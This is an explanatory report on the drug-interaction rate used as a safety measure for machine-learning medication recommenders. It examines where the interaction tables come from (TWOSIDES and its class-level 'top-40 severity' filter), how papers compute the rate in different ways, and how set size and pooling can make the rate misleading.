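# Drug-interaction rates as a safety measure for machine-learning medication recommenders

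## Medication recommenders and drug interactions: the background

A medication recommender is a machine-learning model that takes a patient's recorded diagnoses, procedures and history and outputs a set of drugs or drug classes. Researchers train these models on hospital records and use the recorded prescription, the drugs doctors ordered for that visit, as the correct answer. They usually report accuracy, which is how closely the recommended set matches the recorded prescription, and the interaction rate. The interaction rate, also called the drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate, is the share of drug pairs in the recommended sets that appear in a table of known or suspected interactions. Papers commonly treat a lower interaction rate as the sign of a safer model.

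### From a record to a recommended set

*SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) sets out the task in a form that later papers have mostly kept. A patient's record is a sequence of visits, each with three lists: diagnosis codes, procedure codes and drugs. Each list is a row of zeros and ones with a position for every code in the vocabulary, where a 1 means that the code applies to that visit. The model takes the diagnoses and procedures up to and including the current visit and outputs a row of zeros and ones marking the drugs it recommends. Some models also use the drugs from earlier visits.

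In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman returns to hospital with pneumonia a year after a first stay for heart failure. Her diagnosis codes this time are 486 (pneumonia), 428.0 (heart failure) and 427.31 (atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat), and her procedure code is 96.04 (insertion of a breathing tube). The codes come from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). A neural network condenses both visits into a list of numbers that represents her condition, then uses that list to compute a probability for every drug class. It recommends the classes above a cut-off, which Yang and colleagues set at 0.5. Here are the nine classes with the highest probabilities, next to what her doctors ordered.

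| Rank | Class | Drugs in the class | Probability | Recommended | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B01A | drugs against blood clots | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| 2 | C03C | strong diuretics | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 3 | C07A | beta blockers | 0.82 | yes | yes |
| 4 | J01D | cephalosporins and related antibiotics | 0.77 | yes | yes |
| 5 | A02B | drugs for stomach ulcers and reflux | 0.64 | yes | no |
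| 6 | C10A | cholesterol-lowering drugs | 0.58 | yes | yes |
| 7 | J01F | macrolides and related antibiotics | 0.41 | no | yes |
| 8 | A06A | laxatives | 0.33 | no | no |
| 9 | A12B | potassium | 0.28 | no | yes |

The model recommends six drug classes, the doctors ordered seven, and five are in both sets. The output doesn't include doses, durations or named drugs.

### The hospital records and the drug classes

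Most of this research uses one of two databases from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) describes the older one, which covers more than forty thousand critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012. It holds vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, notes and deaths, with names removed and dates shifted. Version 3.1 of its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations between 2008 and 2022. MIMIC-IV is only loosely an intensive-care database, though people often describe both that way. It includes 94,458 intensive-care stays, but 141,175 of its patients came to the emergency department and were never admitted.

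Yang and colleagues started from 50,206 encounters in MIMIC-III and dropped every patient with only one visit, which left 6,350 patients and 14,995 visits. An average visit had about ten diagnoses, four procedures and eleven medicines. The standard test population is therefore people who returned to hospital and take many drugs at once. An earlier paper, *GAMENet*, by Shang, Xiao and colleagues (2018), kept only the drugs prescribed in the first 24 hours, and its visits average about nine medicines. The diagnosis and procedure codes come from billing data, which hospitals usually finalize after discharge, so a model's input may include a diagnosis that nobody had made when the doctor wrote the first order.

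Most papers classify drugs with the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system. It sorts active substances into five levels according to the organ or system they act on and their therapeutic, pharmacological and chemical properties (Chok, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *HiRef*). The cholesterol drug simvastatin, for example, has the code C10AA01. C stands for the cardiovascular system, C10 for drugs that modify blood lipids, C10A for a subgroup of these, C10AA for the statins, and the full code for simvastatin itself. Recommenders usually stop at the third level, which for simvastatin is C10A. *HiRef* justifies this choice by citing prior studies, so it looks like a matter of convention at least as much as pharmacology.

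The number of classes depends on the data. Yang and colleagues used 131, which is still common, and Shang and colleagues used 145. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (Li, Pan and Qi, 2026) used 201 on MIMIC-IV.

### Accuracy scores

The Jaccard score is the number of drugs in both the recommended and the recorded sets, divided by the number in at least one of them. For the invented patient, that is 5 out of 8, or 0.63.

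The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of recommended classes that the doctors ordered (5 of 6), and recall, the share of ordered classes that the model recommended (5 of 7). Here it is 0.77. For a single visit, F1 equals 2J/(1+J), where J is the Jaccard score, so the two scores always rank candidate sets for that visit in the same order. Reporting both therefore adds very little information.

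The area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC) depends on the ranking of the classes, not on the cut-off. The classes are ranked from highest to lowest probability, and the score is the average of the precision down to each class that the doctors ordered. The patient's seven ordered classes are at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, which gives 0.92.

Real scores are lower. Yang and colleagues report a Jaccard score of 0.52, an F1 of 0.68 and a PRAUC of 0.76 on MIMIC-III. Li and colleagues compare thirteen methods on MIMIC-IV and report the best Jaccard score, 0.50, for their own model. The two results are not comparable because the patients and the medication classes differ, but in both, roughly half of the classes that were recommended or prescribed were in both sets.

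Even within one paper, scores can be based on different units. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a Jaccard score of 0.31 and an F1 of 0.73. If both scores used the same matching rule, a Jaccard score of 0.31 would correspond to an F1 of about 0.48. The reported F1 is higher because it is based on matching ATC classes, a looser standard than the exact drug names used for the Jaccard score.

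All of these scores measure agreement with what doctors did. *GRAIN* (2026), which presents a recommender that works with active ingredients, acknowledges in its limitations section that a recommendation counts as an error even when it is clinically better than the recorded one. Class A02B in the table, for example, counts against the model, although many intensive-care doctors would give a drug from this class to a ventilated patient on a blood thinner to prevent stomach bleeding.

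### What a drug interaction is

Two drugs interact when one alters the effect of the other. Chiang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Drug Recommendation toward Safe Polypharmacy*, cite an estimate that drug interactions cause 195,000 hospitalizations a year in the United States.

Some interactions are pharmacokinetic, in which one drug changes how much of the other is in the blood. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. The simvastatin builds up, and at high levels it can destroy muscle tissue and then damage the kidneys. Other interactions are pharmacodynamic, in which the drugs' effects combine even if neither blood level changes. Warfarin slows the production of clotting factors and aspirin stops platelets from clumping together, so taking both weakens two defences against bleeding.

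Third-level ATC classes work badly for both examples. Clarithromycin is in J01F and simvastatin is in C10A, so a table of classes can mark that pair. But J01F also contains azithromycin, which hardly affects the enzyme, and C10A contains pravastatin, which hardly depends on it, so the mark covers harmless combinations too. Warfarin and low-dose aspirin are both in B01A. Li and colleagues set the diagonal of their interaction table to zero, as is usual, so their count leaves out all interactions within a class, including this well-known danger.

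Potential interactions, clinically relevant interactions and actual harm are easily confused. A potential interaction is a pair of drugs prescribed together that a reference work lists as interacting, regardless of the patient's circumstances. A clinically relevant interaction is a potential interaction that a reviewer judges could harm the particular patient. Actual harm is an injury that the combination causes the patient.

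The invented patient's doctors ordered both J01F and C10A. If the interaction table flags that pair, she has at most a potential interaction. A reviewer with her chart would probably dismiss the flag if the antibiotic was azithromycin, or if the doctor stopped the simvastatin for the week of treatment. Clarithromycin with a high dose of simvastatin would be more concerning, since her kidneys are already failing, but even then she may not develop muscle damage.

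Some measures fall between the first category and the second. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that conduct medical consultations, counts only interacting drug pairs above a severity threshold in its interaction score. It has a separate score for drugs that conflict with the patient's condition, such as certain painkillers in advanced kidney disease. Both scores still rely on rules in a knowledge base rather than evidence that a patient was harmed.

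A real case that Shang and colleagues present shows how far apart the categories can be. The patient had brain cancer, high blood lipids and gout, and on the first visit the doctors ordered fifteen drug classes. Among them were C10A and N02B, a group of painkillers that includes paracetamol. Shang and colleagues call this combination harmful and name myoma, a benign muscle tumour, as a possible effect. The prescription from the second visit no longer included C10A, which they take as a possible sign that the doctors were correcting their decision. The doctors may have been, but the diagnoses for that visit still include high cholesterol, and nothing in the case indicates that the patient had a myoma or that anyone stopped the drug for fear of one. The case is therefore evidence only of a potential interaction.

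### How safety entered the field

Interactions have been a concern for about as long as the modern form of the task has existed. Yang and colleagues point to two methods from 2017 that handled them indirectly, one through a graph of medical knowledge and the other, LEAP, through a correction step after the main training. In 2018 Chiang and colleagues built a model specifically for safety. Given the drugs a patient already takes, it produces either a short ranked list of drugs to avoid, because adding one would be likely to cause a particular adverse reaction, or a list of drugs that are unlikely to cause that reaction if added. They trained it on whole prescriptions labelled by whether they induce the reaction. This defined safety by an outcome, but only a single one, and did not account for dosage.

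In the same year, however, Shang and colleagues introduced the interaction rate as their measure of medication safety. They trained their recommender, GAMENet, to match recorded prescriptions while keeping the rate low. The recorded prescriptions in their test data had a rate of 0.0777, and GAMENet's recommendations had a rate of 0.0749. SafeDrug, published in 2021, uses a training method that lets the user choose a target rate. Its recommendations had a rate of 0.0589, compared with 0.0808 for the doctors' prescriptions.

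Yang and colleagues write that doctors may prescribe interacting drugs by mistake, and that a model that learns from both hospital records and interaction data should end up with a lower interaction rate than human experts. This reasoning treats every flagged pair in the recorded prescriptions as a possible error. But the doctor may have known about the interaction and judged the combination worth the risk, and the interaction rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

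Researchers still report interaction rates, although the models have changed almost completely. Li and colleagues' November 2026 comparison covers methods from 2016 to 2026 and gives an interaction rate for each. Jiang and colleagues had one language model propose a prescription and a second instance of the same model criticize it. They report a rate of 0.0172 on 100 hospital encounters, 77.5% below SafeDrug's. *RES-MR* (2026) adds a patient-risk score and averages it with the interaction score to give a single safety score.

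Authors draw different conclusions from the rate. *User-Adaptive Meta-Learning for Cold-Start Medication Recommendation with Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) introduces it, without qualification, as the metric that "assesses medication safety". In *From Scores to Safe Sets*, Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) state that "safety" refers only to the benchmark's interaction constraint and does not establish clinical safety or clinical usefulness. *GRAIN* is similarly cautious, treating a low rate as evidence that a model avoids known risks and noting that many interactions are unknown.

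### A stand-in for patient outcomes

The interaction rate is a surrogate measure, which means that researchers use it in place of the patient outcome that matters, on the assumption that the two change together. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks.

One practical reason to measure safety indirectly is that the patients in MIMIC took the drugs in their recorded prescriptions, not the sets a model recommended. The databases record deaths, but those deaths followed the doctors' choices, so they cannot directly show how the same patients would have fared on the model's recommendations.

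A surrogate measure can improve while patients do worse. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with placebo around 1990, the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, but more patients died taking them than taking placebo.

A lower interaction rate means better-off patients only if flagged pairs hurt people often enough to matter and the changes a model makes to avoid them do less harm than they prevent. In the invented example, the model's set scores better than the doctors' on this measure because it lacks the pair J01F and C10A. The pair is missing because the model left out one of the two antibiotics for a woman on a ventilator with pneumonia.

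## Where the list of interacting drug pairs comes from

The interaction table determines whether J01F and C10A count as a flagged pair for the woman with pneumonia. Most papers build their table from TWOSIDES, a database of side effects associated with pairs of drugs, which Nicholas Tatonetti and three co-authors released in 2012. *HADRec*, a recommender from October 2026, still takes its interactions from TWOSIDES.

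### Side-effect reports and the reporting ratio

TWOSIDES draws on side-effect reports held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors and patients send these reports voluntarily, and drug companies must forward the ones they receive. A report lists the drugs someone was taking, what went wrong, and often the conditions the drugs were meant to treat. Tatonetti's group used about 1.85 million reports from 2004 to early 2009.

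A report doesn't establish that a drug caused the event, and many events never lead to a report. Publicity also affects how many reports are filed. In 2006 the FDA received more than 18,000 reports linking the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) to heart attacks, probably because news coverage of the drug was heavy.

The reports also don't include how many people took the same drugs without trouble, so researchers can't calculate a risk from them, but they can compare proportions among the reports. Tatonetti Lab's *NSIDES project*, the code and notes for an extension of the database, starts from four counts. In this invented example, the two drugs are clarithromycin and simvastatin, and the event is muscle damage.

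| | Muscle damage | No muscle damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that list both drugs | A = 60 | B = 940 | 1,000 |
| Comparison reports | C = 200 | D = 9,800 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)]

which here is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. Muscle damage appears three times as often in reports that list both drugs as in the comparison reports. That is a statement about reports, and the risk to a patient could be higher or lower.

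The lab also publishes an error for each ratio as a measure of confidence. The usual formula for the error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of 1/A + 1/C − 1/(A+B) − 1/(C+D). In the example, this gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 4.0. With a tenth as many reports in every cell, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from 1.2 to 7.3. If no comparison report mentions the event, a single report of the event with both drugs makes both the ratio and its error infinite.

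Researchers can use these numbers to select dependable examples. *Machine learning liver-injuring drug interactions with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* accepted a TWOSIDES entry as a positive control only if its ratio was at least 5, and as a negative control only if it was below 1. The standard interaction table for medication recommenders is a matrix of zeros and ones that omits both the ratio and the error, so a strong signal from thousands of reports and a weak one from a few dozen both become a 1.

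### How sicker patients produce a signal

Two drugs can have a high reporting ratio without interacting. Suppose that doctors mostly give a certain pair of heart drugs to people with severe heart failure, and that kidney failure appears in 30% of reports about such people and in 5% of reports about everyone else, whichever drugs they take. Of 1,000 reports that list both drugs, 800 concern people with severe heart failure, so kidney failure appears in 240 + 10 = 250, or 25%. Of 10,000 comparison reports, only 1,000 concern such people, so kidney failure appears in 300 + 450 = 750, or 7.5%. The ratio is 3.3 even though the drugs caused none of the kidney failure. The severity of the heart failure confounds the comparison because it affects both which drugs people take and how often their kidneys fail.

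Tatonetti's group tried to correct for this by choosing the comparison reports more carefully. A statistical model estimates each report's propensity score, which is the probability that it lists the drug in question, given the other drugs and the conditions on it. The program sorts the reports into bins with similar scores and, for every report that lists the drug, draws ten from the same bin that don't. In the heart-failure example, perfect matching would produce 8,000 severe cases among the 10,000 comparison reports, so kidney failure would appear in 25% of both groups and the ratio would fall to 1.

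Matching can use only the information on the reports. They don't record how severe a patient's heart failure is, so matching can account for severity only as far as the other drugs listed indicate it. Some bins contain only reports that list the drug. In the later release, the program adds no comparison reports for those bins, so the patients most typical of the treatment have no counterparts.

*Database of adverse events associated with drugs and drug combinations*, which describes a rival database, notes that the method filters out about half of the synthetic associations, meaning those that come from confounding rather than from the drug. That figure comes from tests on single drugs; for drug pairs, Tatonetti's group used a modified version that needed less computation. The paper also cites a general criticism of propensity matching, that it can discard so much data that the groups become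 less alike.

Some evidence supports the database. It contains more of the known interactions than chance would produce. Tatonetti's group also derived interactions between whole drug classes from it and looked for signs of 596 of them in the laboratory results of patients at Stanford's hospital. They found long-term changes for 395, and 47 of those also showed a change within 36 days of starting the combination. The best-known result concerns thiazide diuretics and a common group of antidepressants, the SSRIs. A heart-rhythm abnormality called a prolonged QT interval appeared in 9.3% of patients on both, against 6.5% on thiazides alone and 4.8% on SSRIs alone.

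But the hospital check has the same weakness as the reports, since patients on two drugs may be sicker than patients on one. For example, one of the 47 supported combinations is SSRIs with nystatin, an antifungal that the gut hardly absorbs. Nystatin therefore seems unlikely to interact with an antidepressant, and the combination may have been supported because very ill people take both.

*Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions*, which used TWOSIDES to train a model, rightly warns that the dataset's associations should not be treated as causal, because clinical studies may never have validated most of them. Some papers on medication recommenders are less careful. *Medication Recommendation via Dual Molecular Modalities and Multi-Step Enhancement* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) says the combinations in its interaction table may present "confirmed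 safety risks", but it cites the FDA's reporting system as the source, and reports to that system confirm very little.

### The "top-40 severity" filter

Tatonetti Lab's *Off-label and polypharmacy side effect databases* gives the size of TWOSIDES as 868,221 associations, covering 59,220 drug pairs and 1,301 side effects. The lab could not clearly attribute these associations to one drug of the pair. It lists another 3,782,910 that meet a looser standard, under which the pair only needs a higher score than either drug alone. The version that machine-learning researchers usually download seems to combine the two groups. *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* counts 4,543,686 associations in that version, close to the two groups' total, with 63,473 drug pairs and 1,318 side effects.

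Those pairs involve only 645 drugs, a count that also appears in SNAP's *Polypharmacy side-effect association network*, a public copy of the data. Since 645 drugs can form 207,690 pairs, TWOSIDES links about 31% of all possible pairs to at least one side effect. A warning that applies to nearly a third of all pairs isn't much use, so researchers filter the list.

Yang and colleagues write that they extracted the interactions from TWOSIDES "by Top-40 severity types." *Conditional Generation Net for Medication Recommendation* (2022) uses almost the same words. Neither paper explains who judged the severity, and TWOSIDES has no severity grades.

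SafeDrug's data-processing script follows one that Shang and colleagues released with GAMENet in 2018. It counts how many drug pairs TWOSIDES lists under each side effect and keeps the forty side effects with the fewest pairs. A comment in the script describes this step as filtering for severe side effects, but the calculation doesn't use severity, and no clinician seems to have chosen the forty.

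*On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* removed every side effect with fewer than 500 entries, which cut the number of side effects from 1,318 to 964. The forty rarest are among the 354 removed, so together they must have fewer than 20,000 entries, less than half a percent of the total.

A rare side effect can be severe, but it can also be an ordinary one under an unusual name, because TWOSIDES contains many near-duplicates, such as "high blood pressure" and "increased blood pressure". The dangers that doctors worry about most when they combine drugs, such as bleeding and kidney failure, are common in the reports and so unlikely to pass the filter. A pair that causes bleeding can appear in the table only if someone also reported it with one of the forty rare events.

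### From single drugs to whole classes

TWOSIDES lists interactions between individual substances, although Yang and colleagues describe them as "reported by ATC Third Level codes" and the 2022 paper repeats this description. The processing script converts the substances to classes. For each remaining pair of drugs, it looks up the ATC codes of both, cuts each code to its first four characters and enters a 1 for that pair of classes. It doesn't check how many other drugs in the two classes interact, so one interacting pair of drugs is enough to flag two whole classes.

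Two classes of ten drugs each can form 100 pairs. If only one of those pairs is in the filtered list, the table still marks the two classes as interacting, and every recommendation that contains both has a flagged pair. If doctors chose evenly among the ten drugs in each class, the flag would be right about the actual drugs 1% of the time. But doctors don't choose evenly, and if each of the two interacting drugs made up 60% of the orders in its class and doctors chose them independently, the flag would be right 36% of the time. The table doesn't show which of these situations applies.

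This rule also requires some kind of filter, because without one it would mark almost every pair of classes. If the 31% of pairs in TWOSIDES were scattered at random, even two classes of three drugs each would have a 96% chance of having at least one of those pairs between them.

The script marks more class pairs for drugs with several uses, because these drugs have several ATC codes. The antibiotic ciprofloxacin has codes as a tablet or infusion (J01M), as eye drops (S01A), as ear drops (S02A) and as drops for either (S03A). Taken by mouth, it sharply raises blood levels of the muscle relaxant tizanidine (M03B). If that pair is in the filtered list, the script marks M03B against all of ciprofloxacin's classes that occur in the hospital data. Tizanidine with antibiotic eye drops is then flagged, although hardly any of the antibiotic reaches the blood.

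The zeros in the table are no more reliable than the ones. When a drug in the hospital data has no interaction profile in TWOSIDES, *HADRec* enters zeros for it, so a zero can mean either no evidence of an interaction or no data on the drug. This affects new drugs most. The two versions of TWOSIDES in *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* end with reports from 2009 and 2014, while the prescriptions in MIMIC-IV run to 2022. In a table of drug classes, a new drug gets the same entries as older drugs in its class, which may or may not be correct for it.

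### A table of active ingredients

An obvious remedy is to stop using classes. GRAIN, which came out in August 2026, uses RxNorm, a standard US catalogue of drug names, to convert each medication code into its active ingredients. It then trains with two interaction tables, one for medication codes and one for ingredients. An ingredient table can list clarithromycin and simvastatin as interacting without also listing azithromycin and pravastatin, and it can also include warfarin and aspirin.

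The idea is sound, but the published results don't yet support it. On MIMIC-IV, GRAIN has an interaction rate of 0.0948 on the table of medication codes, compared with 0.1875 for MambaHealth, an earlier recommender that GRAIN's developers rebuilt as their baseline. GRAIN's Jaccard score is higher, at 0.4983 against 0.4488. The paper presents this as evidence that improving safety need not reduce accuracy.

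Halving the baseline's rate is a modest achievement, because that rate is two to four times as high as those of published methods. The paper attributes this gap mainly to a different selection of patients and a low weight on safety in training. GRAIN's rate of 0.0948 is almost double the training target of 0.05 and higher than all eleven published MIMIC-IV rates that the paper reproduces, which range from 0.0425 to 0.0917. This doesn't prove that GRAIN is worse than the other methods, because different papers prepare the data differently.

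GRAIN's interaction rate on the new ingredient table is 0.2063. The paper reports no baseline figure, so readers can't tell whether training with ingredients achieved its aim of lowering the rate of interacting ingredients. The paper attributes the gain in accuracy to the ingredient table, arguing that the two models differ in nothing else, but acknowledges in its limitations section that it lacks the experiments needed to establish this.

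The text is also unfinished. The model is called GRAIN in the abstract but IngMamba in the body, the version of MIMIC-IV is still to be confirmed, and the text still contains a note that the margins of error reported for the two models are identical. All of these figures are provisional until a corrected version appears.

Even a perfect conversion to ingredients would not remove the reporting biases of TWOSIDES, as the paper acknowledges. That would require a different source of interacting drug pairs.

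### Curated lists and how far they differ

The main alternative in machine learning is DrugBank, whose interactions come mostly from people reading the scientific literature. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* used a version with 192,284 drug pairs sorted into 86 types of interaction. Although this list is curated, it has three times as many pairs as TWOSIDES, partly because DrugBank covers more drugs.

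Pharmacists and hospitals rely on clinical reference works such as Stockley's, Lexicomp and Micromedex, whose editors grade each interaction and advise how to handle it. Lexicomp uses letters from A (no known interaction) to X (avoid the combination), with C for pairs that need monitoring and D for pairs where the doctor should consider changing the treatment. Experts disagree on these grades, so the field can't readily use them to replace its forty rare side effects with a severity filter.

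Interaction databases agree less than one might hope. In *Prevalence and associated factors of drug-drug interactions in elderly outpatients*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected the prescriptions of 19,991 people aged 65 or over at a Beijing hospital. Pharmacists looked up all 21,527 drug combinations in Lexicomp, Micromedex and the free database DDInter. The researchers counted an interaction as clinically significant if it had one of the top two grades in Lexicomp or Micromedex, or the top grade in DDInter. These grades don't depend on the patient, so the interactions are still potential ones in this report's terms.

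Lexicomp rated 366 drug combinations as significant interactions, Micromedex 740 and DDInter 245. Of the 1,024 combinations rated significant in at least one database, only 66, about 6%, were rated significant in all three. Some of the disagreement is due to missing drugs, since DDInter covered 73% of the drugs in the study and Lexicomp 88%. To exclude this effect, Liu and colleagues also compared each pair of databases using only combinations of drugs that both covered. They measured agreement between the grades with weighted kappa, which counts large differences more than small ones. A value of 1 means identical grades, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.473 for Lexicomp and Micromedex, 0.364 for Lexicomp and DDInter, and 0.303 for Micromedex and DDInter.

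*Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* compared Stockley's with Drugs.com and MediQ and also found poor agreement. The three together listed 1,684 interactions among the patients' drugs, and 318 of them (18.9%) appeared in all three. Stockley's rated 37.4% of its interactions as severe, while MediQ rated 0.9% of its interactions that way. Stockley's rated 110 interactions as severe that MediQ rated as mild.

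This is partly because some editors use the top grades more readily than others. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* found that Micromedex puts 72% of its interactions in its two highest categories, while the *British National Formulary* classes 25% of its own as severe. A stricter cut-off for Micromedex wouldn't fully reconcile the sources, because they also differ on which interactions exist.

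The choice of reference work could matter as much to a medication recommender as the choice of model. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Micromedex rated 65 of 107 potential interactions as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. A table limited to major interactions would therefore flag almost four times as many of these pairs if it were based on Micromedex rather than Lexicomp. None of these comparisons can show which source is more accurate. Liu and colleagues, for example, collected no data on patient outcomes.

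## How the interaction rate is calculated

Calculating the rate from an interaction table mostly involves counting drug pairs. Papers count these pairs in different ways, so the same recommendations can have quite different rates.

### The formula

Shang and colleagues defined the rate for GAMENet as

DDI rate = Σₖ Σₜ Σᵢⱼ |{(cᵢ, cⱼ) ∈ Ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ : (cᵢ, cⱼ) ∈ E}| / Σₖ Σₜ Σᵢⱼ 1

The index k runs over the patients in the test data, and t runs over each patient's visits. Ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the set of drug classes that the model recommends for patient k at visit t, and cᵢ and cⱼ are two classes in that set. E is the set of pairs that the interaction table marks as interacting. The expression between the vertical bars is 1 if the pair is in E and 0 otherwise. The fraction is therefore the number of recommended pairs that are in E divided by the number of all recommended pairs, with both counted over all patients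 and visits.

Suppose a model recommends 20 drug classes for one patient. A set of n classes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this set has 190. If the table marks 15 of those pairs as interacting, the rate is 15/190, or 7.9%, which papers usually write as 0.079.

Shang and colleagues describe the rate in words as the percentage of recommendations that contain interactions. Taken literally, this description would give a rate of 100% for this patient, because the one recommended set contains a flagged pair. Later papers follow the formula, so a rate of 7.9% doesn't mean that 7.9% of patients receive a flagged pair. If each patient had 20 drug classes, nearly all of them would probably receive one.

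The formula also doesn't specify which values i and j can take. Read literally, Yang and colleagues' version counts each pair in both orders and pairs every class with itself, so the rate in the example becomes 30/400, or 7.5%. Li and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by specifying unordered pairs of different classes.

Some papers report the change as a percentage of the rate in the doctors' prescriptions, which can make it seem larger than it is. GAMENet's reported 3.60% reduction means about three fewer flagged pairs per thousand.

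### Pooling and averaging

GAMENet's formula pools the pairs from all patients and visits before dividing. The alternative is to calculate a rate for each patient and then average the rates. Suppose one patient receives 20 drug classes, which form 190 pairs, 15 of them flagged as interacting. A second patient receives three classes, which form three pairs, one of them flagged. Pooling gives (15 + 1)/(190 + 3), or 8.3%. The patients' separate rates are 7.9% and 33.3%, which average 20.6%.

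Both calculations are legitimate, but they weight patients differently. Pooling gives the first patient about 63 times the weight of the second, because the first has 190 drug pairs and the second has three. Averaging gives both patients the same weight, so one flagged pair in a short prescription can change the result a lot.

Li and colleagues pool the pairs, while *MedConsultBench* averages over cases. Fan, Li and Zhu (2026) average over visits in *IngMamba*, the paper that presents GRAIN. They say earlier work used this calculation, but it doesn't match GAMENet's formula. Yang and colleagues define each patient's rate by pooling the pairs from that patient's visits. If the two sets in the example came from two visits by the same patient, their definition would give 8.3% and *IngMamba*'s would give 20.6%.

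A recommendation of a single class has no pairs, so it doesn't affect the pooled rate. But both *MedConsultBench* and *IngMamba* give it a rate of zero and include it in the average. In the example, a third patient with one recommended class would lower the average from 20.6% to 13.7% and leave the pooled rate at 8.3%.

Li and colleagues average their accuracy scores over patients but pool the interaction rate. A patient with three drugs and a patient with 20 therefore count equally towards accuracy, but the patient with 20 has far more influence on the interaction rate.

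### The effect of set size

If the model adds five classes that interact with nothing to the earlier patient's 20, the set has 300 pairs and the rate falls from 7.9% to 15/300, or 5.0%. All 15 flagged pairs remain, and the patient has five more drugs to take, each with its own side effects.

If the model instead drops one class that is part of six flagged pairs, nine of the remaining 171 pairs are flagged, or 5.3%. The padded set therefore has a lower interaction rate than this set, even though it contains six more flagged pairs.

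Adding a class lowers the rate whenever the flagged share of its new pairs is smaller than the current rate. With 20 classes and 15 flagged pairs, the rate is 15/190, or 7.9%. A 21st class would form 20 new pairs. If one of them is flagged (5%), the rate falls to 16/210, or 7.6%, although the patient now has an additional potential interaction. Dropping one of the original 20 classes that is part of only one flagged pair raises the rate to 14/171, or 8.2%, although the patient now has one fewer.

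Li and colleagues prove a version of this rule for model training. Minimizing the rate lowers the scores of classes whose share of flagged pairs is above the pooled rate and raises the scores of those below it. They present this as a way to fit the penalty to the structure of the prescription. Minimizing the rate also rewards a model for recommending drugs that rarely interact, whether or not the patient needs them, although the part of training that rewards accuracy counteracts this. They limit this problem by accepting only models whose average number of recommended drugs stays within 10% of its starting value. They also report the number of flagged pairs alongside the rate, which seems sensible.

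Published results suggest that set size matters in practice. Mu and colleagues compare eleven models on MIMIC-IV and report the average number of drug classes each one recommends. Multiplying a model's interaction rate by the number of pairs in a set of its average size gives a rough count of flagged pairs per visit. Here are three of the models.

| Model | Interaction rate | Average number of classes | Pairs in a set of that size | Estimated flagged pairs |
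|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0783 | 8.6 | 32 | 2.5 |
| LEAP | 0.0688 | 11.4 | 59 | 4.0 |
| SafeDrug | 0.0604 | 13.7 | 87 | 5.2 |

SafeDrug has the lowest rate of all eleven models, but its recommendations seem to contain about twice as many flagged pairs as those of logistic regression, a simple statistical method that uses no interaction data. These counts are estimates, because sets vary in size and large ones contribute disproportionately many pairs. Lower rates don't always go with larger sets. GAMENet has a high rate and very large sets, and when Yang and colleagues trained SafeDrug with stricter target rates, its sets became smaller, so the rate and the number of flagged pairs fell together.

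Mu and colleagues note that a larger set of medications may bring a higher risk of adverse reactions, but they treat the set's size as background information. A reader who looks only at the interaction rate would miss this risk.

### What the rate leaves out

The calculation uses only a list of drug classes and a table of zeros and ones, with no other information about the patient or the treatment. Potassium (A12B) and the diuretic spironolactone (C03D), for example, both raise the level of potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can stop the heart. The danger of combining them depends on the dose of each drug, how many days the patient takes both, how well the kidneys remove potassium, and whether anyone measures the blood level and adjusts the treatment.

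If the table marks a pair of drugs, prescribing them together adds exactly one flagged pair in every case. A small dose for one day with regular blood tests counts the same as three weeks of high doses without tests in someone whose kidneys are failing. The calculation also leaves out liver function, although liver disease changes how quickly the body clears many drugs. It doesn't include the route of administration either, so antibiotic eye drops can count the same as an infusion.

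The interaction rate does not account for severity, except in *MedConsultBench*, which uses a severity threshold. A pair that occasionally causes a rash and a pair that can cause fatal bleeding each count once, so a model could lower its rate by removing two minor interactions and adding a potentially fatal one.

Timing is a particular problem for hospital stays that last weeks. Shang and colleagues used only the drugs from the first 24 hours, so the patient probably took them close together. Yang and colleagues describe no such limit. When a set covers a whole stay, an antibiotic stopped on day 2 forms a pair with a drug started on day 9, even if the two were never in the body at the same time.

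### The doctors' own rate

Papers usually compare a model's rate with the rate in the recorded prescriptions. For MIMIC-III, the recorded rate is about 8% in both the GAMENet and SafeDrug papers.

Mu and colleagues put the doctors' rate at about 6% and credit the figure to Yang and colleagues. This looks like a mix-up, because 0.0589 is the rate of SafeDrug's recommendations and 0.06 is the target rate used to train it. The difference matters because a model with a rate of 7% is safer than the doctors by this measure if their rate is 8%, but more dangerous if it is 6%.

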